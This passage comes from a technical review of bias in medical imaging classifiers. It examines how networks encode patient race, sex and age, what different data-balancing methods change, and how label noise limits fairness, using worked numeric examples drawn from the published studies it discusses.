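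|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

A negative correlation means networks with less information about age were fairer, as expected if they used age as a shortcut. The correlation was strongest with the biased data and absent with the balanced data. With the biased data, reversing the age signal roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced accuracy.

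The result for the original data is harder to interpret because the fairer networks were also less accurate, and a detector that gets worse for everyone can have a smaller gap for that reason alone. A test of race and enlarged hearts on CheXpert avoids this problem because some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. In that test, unfairness rose with how strongly the networks encoded race (correlation 0.47). These results are good evidence that the way the network learned to encode race contributed to the gap.

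Brown and colleagues found no such pattern in a network that diagnoses skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. These conditions could produce a shortcut, but changing how strongly the network encoded age did not reliably change the gap. The gap may exist because acne looks different in older people, or because the training set had too few examples of it. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, however, because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

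Shortcut testing shows whether a way of training tends to produce a shortcut, but not how much a particular trained network relies on it. The test requires an intervention that widely varies how strongly the network encodes group information, and enough patients in each group to estimate the error rates.

### Removing race from finished models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six pretrained image encoders. Most had been trained on everyday photographs, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from another collection. The researchers froze the encoders and trained simple classifiers for ten findings, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They then subtracted from each representation the part that could be predicted linearly from a patient characteristic, such as sex, retrained the classifiers,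 and measured how far their AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUROC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Strongly encoded characteristics were often of little use to the classifiers. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell when the characteristic was removed, and the choice of encoder explained almost none. Removing race barely changed the average gap in AUROC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because for each finding it compares the best-served of four groups with the worst-served, and some of the groups are small.

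But a small fall in AUROC is weak evidence against harmful use of group information. Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for well patients and 2 for ill ones. With a threshold of 1, it flags 16 per cent of well patients. If it adds 0.5 to the score of everyone in a group that makes up a fifth of the patients, it flags 31 per cent of the well patients in that group, but its overall AUROC falls only from 0.921 to 0.917. The AUROC within each group doesn't change. In Kim and colleagues' data, the racial gap in false-positive rates was about twice the gap in AUROC, but their removal test measured only the AUROC gap.

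Retraining also allowed the classifiers to replace race with features correlated with it. The subtraction removed only the information that a weighted sum can recover. A small neural network could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. The claim in the study's title is only that the models make little linear use of this information.

### How the hospital took the picture

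Some of the information about race in an X-ray comes from the way staff took it. A patient who is too ill to stand has the X-ray taken in bed, usually from front to back, and it looks different from a standing X-ray. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, a network could learn a feature that indicates both illness and race without detecting any physical difference between the groups.

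William Lotter's 2024 study found that adjusting for such differences in how the images were made reduced underdiagnosis bias. Unlike a probe result, a change in the fairness gap is evidence of harm. Lotter's result also suggests that hospitals may be able to reduce some of the bias by changing how they produce and prepare their images.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the patient's position as one of the main things that let networks detect race. Following Lotter, they used only frontal X-rays, then tested whether cropping each image to a box around the lungs would weaken the encoding further. On patients from another hospital, the AUROC of a probe for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUROC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial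 groups also shrank slightly, from 0.078 to 0.068. At the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the encoding, and the difference between groups grew a little. Blacking out everything except the lungs weakened the encoding more, but reduced accuracy at the new hospital.

Randomly altering the training images, known as augmentation, can also help. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang et al., 2024) reports that augmentation reduced disparities in error rates on chest X-rays by about 5 per cent between racial groups, 14 per cent between age groups and 22 per cent between the sexes. It also made the patients' demographics harder to detect. But augmentation can make a network more robust in other ways, so the smaller disparities may not be due to weaker encoding of demographics.

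### Mislabelled patients and separable groups

A network can also do harm by reproducing mistakes in its training labels, and group information then determines who is harmed. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, consider a dataset in which doctors missed the illness of some patients in one group and recorded them as healthy. Subgroup separability is their term for how easily a classifier can tell from an image which group a person belongs to.

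Their argument starts from an identity. For an image x, the share of recorded positive labels is

P(Y | x) = P(Y | x, A = 1) P(A = 1 | x) + P(Y | x, A = 2) P(A = 2 | x)

Ordinary training pushes the network's score towards this value. Suppose 200 patients, 100 from each group, have the same suspicious shadow, and 60 in each group are ill. Doctors have missed a quarter of the ill patients in group 2, so the labels record 60 ill patients in group 1 and 45 in group 2.

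If the rest of the image reveals the group, P(A | x) is close to 1 for the correct group. The network then learns a risk of 60 per cent for group 1 and 45 per cent for group 2. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it flags everyone in group 1 and misses all 60 ill patients in group 2. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the network learns a single risk of 105 in 200, or 52.5 per cent. It then flags everyone, including the ill patients in group 2, because the correct labels in group 1 raise the single risk above the threshold.

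This protection fails if doctors miss enough of the illness in group 2. If they had missed 40 per cent of it, only 36 of the group's patients would have a positive label. A network that could not separate the groups would learn a risk of 96 in 200, or 48 per cent, and would miss the ill patients in both groups. The error rates would be the same in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the problem even if the test labels were correct.

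Jones and colleagues measured separability, or how well a classifier can predict a patient's group from an image, in five collections of medical images. Classifiers predicted sex from photographs of the retina with an AUROC of only 0.64, skin type from photographs of skin conditions with 0.89, and sex from MIMIC-CXR X-rays with 0.99. The researchers then relabelled a random quarter of the ill patients in one group, trained ten disease classifiers for each combination of dataset and attribute, and tested them on the original labels.

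Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above that, accuracy tended to fall more in the mislabelled group as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where the correctly labelled men also lost some accuracy. Jones and colleagues think the network had learned separate rules for the sexes, so it had fewer examples from which to learn each rule.

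The pattern fits the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are photographs of skin or eyes. The datasets also differ in size and in the diseases they cover, so separability may not be the only reason for the difference. A cleaner test would vary separability within one dataset.

Jones and colleagues also probed the trained networks. Networks trained on the wrong labels encoded the group more strongly where the images made it easier to recognise, but those trained on the original labels showed no significant relation of this kind. Wrong labels thus seem to lead a network to encode the group, since it needs group information to reproduce the errors.

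### Encoding strength and fairness gaps

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest attempt to connect encoding with unfairness. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed. With ordinary training, this difference reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

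For each label and grouping, Yang and colleagues compared networks trained with different settings. Networks that encoded the group more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. They also rebalanced the test patients by age, race and disease, much as Glocker and colleagues had done. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained, so the make-up of the test set did not fully explain them.

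Yang and colleagues say in a heading that encoding "leads to fairness gaps", but their results are correlations, which can't establish that encoding causes the gaps. The networks differed in their training settings, and a setting such as a weaker penalty on large weights could increase both the encoding and the gap. They also acknowledge that a network may encode a group without using it.

Several methods narrowed the gaps on new patients from the same hospital. One of them, DANN, trains a second network to predict the group from Z and adjusts the feature extractor to make that prediction fail. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, which DANN and another method could close while keeping a similar AUROC. However, narrowing the gaps made calibration worse. For "no finding", the networks with smaller gaps in error rates differed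 more between groups in how well predicted risks matched actual frequencies.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the MIMIC-CXR networks on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate at the original hospital were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's fairness gap at the original hospital and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

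The gap between two groups' error rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the original hospital plus the difference in how much each group's error rate rises. One network, trained on CheXpert to recognise "no finding", had almost no gap between women and men on that dataset. When Yang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill women it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points and the share of ill men by 0.8, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Reducing the gap on CheXpert further could not have prevented this, because it was already close to zero.

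A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use a network. Yang and colleagues therefore compared rules for choosing a network using only the original hospital's data. They considered only networks that were nearly as accurate as the best, and measured how much less fair each rule's choice was than the fairest network in 42 combinations of new dataset, label and grouping. Choosing the network that encoded the least group information gave smaller fairness gaps on the new data, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

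The p-values for these comparisons, 10⁻⁹⁴ for the choice of rule and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training, overstate the strength of the evidence. A rank test on 42 results per side cannot produce values that small. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each option, and more resampling would make them even smaller without any new patients or hospitals. The 42 combinations also overlap, since they share networks and test images. Only one of the five outside collections recorded race. The ranking of the rules is useful evidence, but it comes from only a few hospitals.

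### Does encoding explain unfairness?

Parikh and colleagues argue that encoding the group does not by itself explain unfairness. When base rates differ, even a perfect detector's predictions carry some information about the group, so a network can encode the group without being unfair. In their experiments, the strength of the encoding was also a poor predictor of the gap from one task to another. On data with an artificially widened difference in base rates, ordinary networks for chest X-rays encoded the group much more strongly than those for the criminal records in COMPAS, but their gaps in equalized odds were smaller, at 0.09 and 0.10 compared with 0.15.

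This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' correlations, which compare networks trained for the same task on the same data. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, among networks trained on the biased data, those that encoded age more strongly were less fair. But among networks that predicted age equally well, with an average error of about nine years, those trained on the biased data were 24 times as unfair as those trained on the balanced data. Whether encoding age did any harm therefore depended on how age and disease were related in the training data.

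A developer choosing among equally accurate networks for one task therefore has some reason to prefer the one that encodes group information least. But an auditor who examines a single network and finds an AUROC of 0.98 for predicting sex cannot conclude that the network treats women or men unfairly. A low AUROC would not show that the network is fair either, since a performance gap between groups could come from scarce data or from a disease that looks different in one group.

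Parikh and colleagues prove that harmless encoding is possible, but they don't show how common it is in hospitals, and they agree that the ordinary networks they trained encoded more than accurate prediction required. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* offers a possible reason why studies of removing group information disagree. It proves that such methods face basic limits when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. Any advantage is more likely to appear at a new hospital, where Yang and colleagues found one.

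## What balancing the training data changes and what it leaves

Brown and colleagues found no age shortcut in networks trained on X-rays of ill and well patients of similar ages. Their result suggests balancing the data and retraining as a simple remedy for an unfair network. But researchers use "balancing" for at least four different operations, and a dataset balanced in one sense can still be unbalanced in another.

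### Four operations with one name

Equalising group counts gives every group the same number of examples. Equalising base rates makes the outcome equally common in every group, so a person's group no longer helps predict it. Cell balancing gives the same number of examples to every cell, which is a combination of a group and a label. Adding examples means collecting or generating new ones, usually for the groups or cells that have the fewest.

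A developer can balance the data by adding new examples. Without new data, the developer can discard some examples (subsampling) or keep them all and multiply each one's loss by a weight (reweighting). The table shows the effective number of the hospital's patients in each cell after reweighting, with the weight per patient in brackets.

| | Group 1, ill | Group 1, well | Group 2, ill | Group 2, well | Base rates |
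|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80 | 720 | 60 | 140 | 10%, 30% |
| Equal group counts | 50 (0.63) | 450 (0.63) | 150 (2.5) | 350 (2.5) | 10%, 30% |
| Equal base rates | 112 (1.40) | 688 (0.96) | 28 (0.47) | 172 (1.23) | 14%, 14% |
| Cell balancing | 250 (3.13) | 250 (0.35) | 250 (4.17) | 250 (1.79) | 50%, 50% |

The weights that equalise base rates come from the shares in the original data:

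weight(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

For ill patients in group 2, this is 0.20 × 0.14 / 0.06 = 0.47. Subsampling wastes more data. Equalizing the group counts would leave 400 of the 1,000 patients, and balancing the cells would leave 240. Filling every cell to 720 instead would take 1,880 new patients.

Equalising group counts does not change the base rates, so a marker of group 2 still helps predict illness. The faint shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in well ones. After group counts are equalised, a network that can distinguish the groups still gives a patient with the shadow a risk of 31 per cent in group 1 and 63 per cent in group 2. With equal base rates, it gives both patients 39 per cent. Cell balancing makes half of the weighted patients ill, so the network gives both patients 80 per cent. Uncorrected, these scores are far too high for the real hospital.

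Developers often equalise only the number of examples with each label, since this requires no record of anyone's group. In the example, they would keep all 140 ill patients and a random 140 of the 860 well ones. Group 1 would then have 80 ill patients and about 117 well ones, and group 2 would have 60 ill and about 23 well. The base rates would become about 41 and 72 per cent, so the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to about 32.

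Equalising the labels can also make the group sizes unequal (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*). Suppose a dataset has 400 people, 200 in each of two groups. Group 2 contains all 100 of the people who are ill and 100 of the 300 who are well. If a developer equalises the labels by keeping only 100 of the well people, chosen at random, group 2 will make up about two-thirds of the remaining data.

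### Where a more even dataset helped

The best-controlled test of how group counts affect a classifier is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020). They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25. They held constant the number of images and the number of cases of each disease in women and men, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

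When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even mix. Networks trained on an even mix did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore caused no detectable drop in performance for women, which fits the positive transfer in the teacher-mixture model. Tests with two other network designs and with CheXpert gave the same pattern. But 43.5 per cent of the images in the main collection are already of women, so the experiment shows the harm of a much more skewed dataset rather than the benefit of balancing this one.

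In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues separated the effects of group counts and base rates by training networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones on red or blue backgrounds. In one series, they cut the share of blue images from 50 per cent to 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, equally among even and odd digits. In another, they linked the colour to the label. Bias grew in both series, even in networks trained with methods meant to reduce it.

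A dataset can have either problem without the other, so it matters which balancing method a developer picks. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared several methods on a classifier that predicted which of 28 professions a person had from their online biography. Without balancing, the classifier recognised some professions more reliably in women and others in men, with a typical gap in true-positive rates of 16.0 points. Giving women and men equal weight overall reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. Giving them equal weight within each profession, which also equalises the base rates, reduced it to 9.7, and cell balancing reduced it to 7.4.

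Accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent to 79.4 when the genders had equal weight within each profession, and to 74.7 with cell balancing. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from using gender as a clue. Cell balancing also gives a rare profession as much weight as a common one, so a few biographies can have a large influence.

Han and colleagues also used a set of tweets split equally between two varieties of English and between positive and negative sentiment. But variety and sentiment were linked, and the gap was 31.0 points. Balancing the two varieties within each sentiment raised accuracy from 71.6 to 74.0 per cent and cut the gap to 21.5 points, which is still more than two-thirds of its original size.

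### Simple balancing against more complicated methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested balancing on four standard benchmarks. The tasks were to identify blond hair in CelebA, classify birds in Waterbirds, spot toxic online comments in CivilComments, and judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another in MultiNLI. The groups in CivilComments depended on whether a comment mentioned an identity such as "Muslim", and those in MultiNLI on whether a sentence contained a negation. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst-served cell. Group DRO is a more complicated method that keeps shifting weight during training towards the cells with the highest loss.

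| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal labels, by subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Equal labels, by reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Equal cells, by subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Equal cells, by reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
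| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Cell balancing matched group DRO within the margin of error on every benchmark except MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, subsampling did so with only 224 of the 4,795 images, because it cut each of the four cells to the size of the smallest, which had 56. So few images were probably enough because the networks had already learned general visual features from another collection.

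Subsampling CivilComments to equal labels lowered the worst accuracy, more likely because it discarded most of the harmless comments than because of the problem in the hospital example. Equalising the labels does widen the difference in the share of toxic comments between the two groups, from about 8 points to 20 by the dataset's counts. But reweighting to the same proportions raised the worst accuracy to 67.5 per cent.

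Idrissi and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying subsampling before reweighting, because it is faster and holds up better in long training runs. In an artificial example, they found that a reweighted model did well only if they stopped training at the right moment. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that weights stop mattering once a large model fits every example. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why discarding data can help, based on linear classifiers whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme values are fairly common, a larger group will contain more of them and push the boundary towards the smaller group. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this effect.

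Developers who balance the data still have to record groups. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and stopping time for every method, including ordinary training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-cell accuracy fell by 10 points for subsampled cells and by 13 to 24 points for the other methods in the table.

### Synthetic patients

When a cell contains few people, a generative model can supply more images for it. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, to produce images with a requested diagnosis and, in some versions, a requested sex or hospital. They could then generate equal numbers of images of women and men for each condition, while keeping each condition as common as before, and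 add them to the real ones.

A chest X-ray classifier trained on CheXpert was tested on images from the US National Institutes of Health. Training with synthetic images improved its average AUROC by 5.2 per cent and reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6 per cent. On new CheXpert patients, the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7 per cent. These are relative changes, so the original gaps may have been small. The image generator used for these results was given only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race, so the gaps shrank without deliberate balancing of the groups, perhaps because more varied images made the classifier better at recognising disease in everyone.

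The skin-disease experiment did balance the training data by sex. Ktena and colleagues cut the under-represented sex to at most 100 training images and measured how many high-risk conditions, such as melanoma, the classifier detected. Adding images generated for a requested condition and sex improved detection by 27.3 per cent on patients similar to those in the training data and by 63.5 per cent on patients from Australia, where it also greatly narrowed the gap between the sexes. Repeating the scarce real images narrowed the gap only slightly.

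This comparison favours the synthetic images because the generator was trained on unlabelled photographs that the classifier never received, including some from the Australian collection. Part of the gain may therefore come from this extra real data. Ktena and colleagues warn that a biased generator can make matters worse, for example by producing only one typical version of a disease for some group. They do not regard synthetic images as a replacement for collecting real ones.

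### Equal numbers of faces, unequal accuracy

Face recognition networks trained on equal numbers of women and men can still be more accurate for men. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks, one for each combination of two collections of faces, three loss functions and seven mixes of women and men. They tested each network on four sets of photographs. When they balanced the collections by removing men, the networks were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, the network had failed almost completely for both sexes.

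The next table shows results for the best combination of collection and loss function on photographs of white people. Each figure is the percentage of matching pairs that the network recognised, at a threshold where it wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Women in the training data | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9 | 97.7 | −6.8 |
| 75% | 98.6 | 97.6 | 1.0 |
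| 50% | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 99.2 | 96.5 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 99.5 | 94.9 | 4.6 |

With this combination, the gap was smallest at 75 per cent women in all four test sets, but mainly because the network got worse for men. In the table, going from 50 to 75 per cent women lowers the rate for men by about 0.7 points and raises the rate for women by only about 0.1. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, also notes that a mix chosen for equal accuracy will not give the best accuracy for either sex.

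Keeping all the data was sometimes better for both women and men. With the same loss function and collection, the network did slightly better on women in most test sets when it was trained on the full, mostly male collection than when the researchers removed men to balance it. With a simpler loss function, training on the balanced collection was better for both.

The remaining gap seems to come from the images themselves rather than the number of images per group. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* that two photographs of the same woman tend to get lower similarity scores than two of the same man, while photographs of two different women tend to get higher scores than photographs of two different men. Both tendencies make it harder to tell whether two photographs show the same woman. They persisted among faces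 with neutral expressions, and among faces with no hair or hat covering the forehead.

In the teacher-mixture model, too, equal group sizes were not enough to remove bias when the groups differed in spread. Something similar may hold for race. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) found less bias after training on African faces alone than on a racially balanced set. It also found that adding photographs of people already in a dataset, rather than adding new people, could in some cases raise accuracy for every racial group. The number of people or images therefore doesn't fully describe how much a network can learn about a group.

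### Cues that nobody balanced

Cell balancing and equal base rates are meant to remove the link between group and label, which remains when only the group counts are equal. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether removing this link from the data also removes it from a network's predictions. Their networks recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and activities in a similar collection called imSitu. They then used a second network to infer from these predictions whether the person in the photograph was a woman or a man.

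The true labels also carry information about gender, since some objects appear more often with women. Wang and colleagues made the same guess from the true labels, after adding random errors until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. On COCO, the guess was right 70.5 per cent of the time from the predictions and 60.5 per cent from the labels, an excess of 9.9 points. They then discarded images until each object appeared about equally often with women and men. Both accuracies fell, to 63.2 and 52.9 per cent, but the excess was 10.4 points. On imSitu, the excess went from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

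Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled cues in the photographs. For example, a balanced dataset might have 100 photographs each of women cooking, men cooking, women doing something else and men doing something else. If children appear in 60 of the photographs of women cooking, 30 of men cooking, 30 of other women and 10 of other men, a child is still a useful clue to cooking. Of the 130 photographs with children, 90 show cooking. A network that relied on this clue would label 90 of the 200 women as cooking but only 40 of the 200 men.

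Another of their tests supports this explanation. They trained on the original COCO photographs with a black box over every person, and about half of the excess remained. Much of the information about gender must therefore have come from the surroundings or the shape of the box.

The size of the excess is harder to interpret. The second network received the object recogniser's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and detailed scores can reveal more about a person even if the final decisions are no more biased. Balancing had also cut COCO from 22,826 training images to 6,156 and made the recogniser much less accurate. The experiment shows that balancing left information about gender in the scores, but it didn't measure whether the recogniser made more mistakes for women or for men.

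### When balancing removes the dependence

Schrouff and colleagues worked out when removing the link between group and label in the training data also makes a network's predictions robust to that link. They describe each task with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In X-ray diagnosis, an arrow runs from the disease to the image, because the disease produces the visible signs. Another may run from the group to the image.

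An image can then contain signs of disease (S), traits that depend only on the group (G), and mixed features that depend on both. Equalising the base rates works if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same diagnosis, S does not depend on the group.
- In the balanced data, once S is known, nothing else in the image helps to predict the diagnosis.

The best predictor for the balanced data then uses only S, and its average loss stays the same if the link between group and disease later changes. This assumes that the disease remains equally common overall and that each cell's images look the same as before.

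The reason is visible in the formula for the odds of illness when S and G are separate:

odds(ill | S, G) = P(ill)/P(well) × P(S | ill)/P(S | well) × P(G | ill)/P(G | well)

Suppose G reveals the hospital patient's group exactly. In the original data, 43 per cent of ill patients and 16 per cent of well ones belong to group 2, so the last factor is 2.6 for group 2 and 0.68 for group 1. After equalising the base rates, group 2 makes up 20 per cent of both the ill and the well. The last factor is then 1 for everyone, so ordinary training does not encourage the network to use G.

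Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this with handwritten digits. A network had to tell low digits from high ones, and a strip of coloured noise marked each image's group. When 95 per cent of low digits and 10 per cent of high ones had a red strip in training, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 38 per cent on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. Balancing the training data raised this to 84 per cent. A linear probe could also no longer recover the colour from the representation, so balancing can sometimes remove the group information itself as well as stop the network from using it.

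The researchers then added a green cross whose position also correlated with the digit, and balanced the data only for colour. The lowest accuracy in any group was 56 per cent. This is the same problem as with the children in the kitchen, except that here they knew the hidden cue.

#### A balanced dataset with a biased best predictor

Mixed features cause a different failure, which no amount of data can fix. Suppose the images show only one sign, which appears in everyone who is ill and everyone in group 2, and a balanced dataset has 100 ill and 100 healthy people from each of the two groups. The sign appears in 300 people, 200 of them ill, so the best estimate of the risk is two-thirds with the sign and zero without it.

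Everyone in group 2 has the sign and gets a score of two-thirds. In group 1 only the ill half has it, so the average score is one-third. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model flags every well person in group 2 and no well person in group 1, although the groups are the same size and have the same base rate. Only another feature that separates illness from group membership would help. A real disease sign is unlikely to be so extreme, but heart width, which depends on both body size and disease, is a milder example.

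#### A dependence that balancing creates

Balancing can also create a new link when the label is an effect of the inputs rather than their cause. Suppose a model predicts whether a clinic admits a patient, which depends on severity and insurance. There are 200 insured and 200 uninsured people, and half of each group has severe disease. The clinic admits 90 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild cases among the insured, compared with 60 and 10 per cent, respectively, among the uninsured.

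It therefore admits 130 insured people, 90 of them severe, and turns away 70, of whom 10 are severe. Among the uninsured it admits 70, 60 of them severe, and turns away 130, of whom 40 are severe. Cell balancing gives each of these four cells a weight of 100. The share of severe cases among the insured becomes

½ × 90/130 + ½ × 10/70 = 42 per cent

and the same calculation gives 58 per cent for the uninsured. Severity and insurance were unrelated in the original data, but in the balanced data they are linked. A developer who then forces the model's scores to be independent of insurance will push it to discard some of what it knows about severity. Schrouff and colleagues saw this kind of interference in a test on product reviews, where the label was whether readers had found a review helpful.

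Developers seldom know the full causal graph, so they may have to infer from the results which condition failed. On CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing sex and blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 31 to 67 per cent, compared with 84 per cent overall. Starting from a network pretrained on other photographs raised the worst group's accuracy to 73 per cent but hardly changed the difference in error rates. Poor features were therefore probably not the main problem, and further tests pointed to another cue that the researchers had not balanced.

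### Which problems each operation can repair

Balancing works best when examples are missing for reasons that depend only on group and label. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) describe such a case in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, where a dataset loses some of the positive examples from a disadvantaged group. The remaining examples still resemble the missing ones. If the hospital had lost the records of 30 of its 60 ill patients in group 2, giving the other 30 a weight of 2 would restore the right proportions. Equalising the base rates would not, because the true rates are 10 and 30 per cent. Choosing this weight requires knowing the true rates from another source.

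| Problem in the training data | Operation that can help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples to learn a group's features | Adding real examples, or synthetic ones as a supplement | Equal counts by subsampling add nothing for the small group |
| Enough examples, but one group outweighs another in the loss | Equal group counts | Weights may have little effect in a large network that fits every example |
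| A link between group and label that will not hold elsewhere | Equal base rates or cell balancing | Unrecorded cues and mixed features can keep the link alive |
| Examples missing from one cell at random | Reweighting to the true proportions | Someone has to know the true proportions |
| One group is harder to classify | More examples of that group, sometimes beyond an equal share | The gap may close mostly through losses in the other group |

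A real difference in base rates between groups is not an error in the data. A developer may still want to stop a network from relying on it, but doing so makes the network's risk estimates less accurate.

None of these operations corrects wrong labels, and cell balancing can make them more harmful. In the hospital example, a well patient from group 2 who is recorded as ill has a weight of 4.17, twelve times that of a well patient from group 1.

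## Label errors, uneven noise and unrecorded groups

Balancing changes how many examples a network learns from, or how much each one counts, but not the measurements, labels and attributes in each patient's record. Adding more patients from the same source has the same limitation.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Imagine training a model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and taking the majority vote of all these models for each patient. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available measurements. Bias, here a purely statistical term, is the error that comes from the majority vote differing from the best predictor. Variance is the error that comes from single models differing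 from the vote. If Eₐ is the expected error in group a, then

Eₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

gap = | (N₂ − N₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (V₂ − V₁) |

For yes-or-no predictions, some contributions to the variance are negative, because a model that departs from a wrong vote gets the right answer.

More examples reduce the variance, and a better model reduces the bias, such as the error of a linear classifier that has to compromise between two groups' rules. Reducing the noise requires better measurements.

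Suppose half of the ill patients in each group of the example hospital have a form of the illness that does not show on an X-ray. The best predictor classifies these patients as healthy, because most patients with a clear X-ray are healthy. It misclassifies 40 of the 800 patients in group 1 and 30 of the 200 in group 2, so the lowest achievable error rates are 5 and 15 per cent.

A real network does worse than this because its training data is limited. Chen and colleagues assume that the error in each group falls along a curve of the form

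error(n) = δ + αn^(−β)

where n is the number of examples and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. Let β be 0.5, and suppose limited data currently adds 2 points to the error in group 1 and 8 points in group 2. The errors are then 7 and 23 per cent, a gap of 16 points. With 100 times as many patients, the added errors fall to 0.2 and 0.8 points, and the gap to 10.6. Even unlimited data leaves a gap of 10 points.

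A blood test that detected 80 per cent of the hidden cases and gave false alarms for 2 per cent of well patients would reduce the lowest achievable errors to 2.8 per cent for group 1 and 4.4 per cent for group 2. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it uses new information or makes worse predictions than the best possible ones. Without the blood test, equal errors in this hospital would require raising group 1's error to 15 per cent.

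They applied the method to census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between women and men in missed high earners by 40 per cent. But their fitted curves imply that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives. In a supplementary test on book reviews, they estimated that more examples from the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

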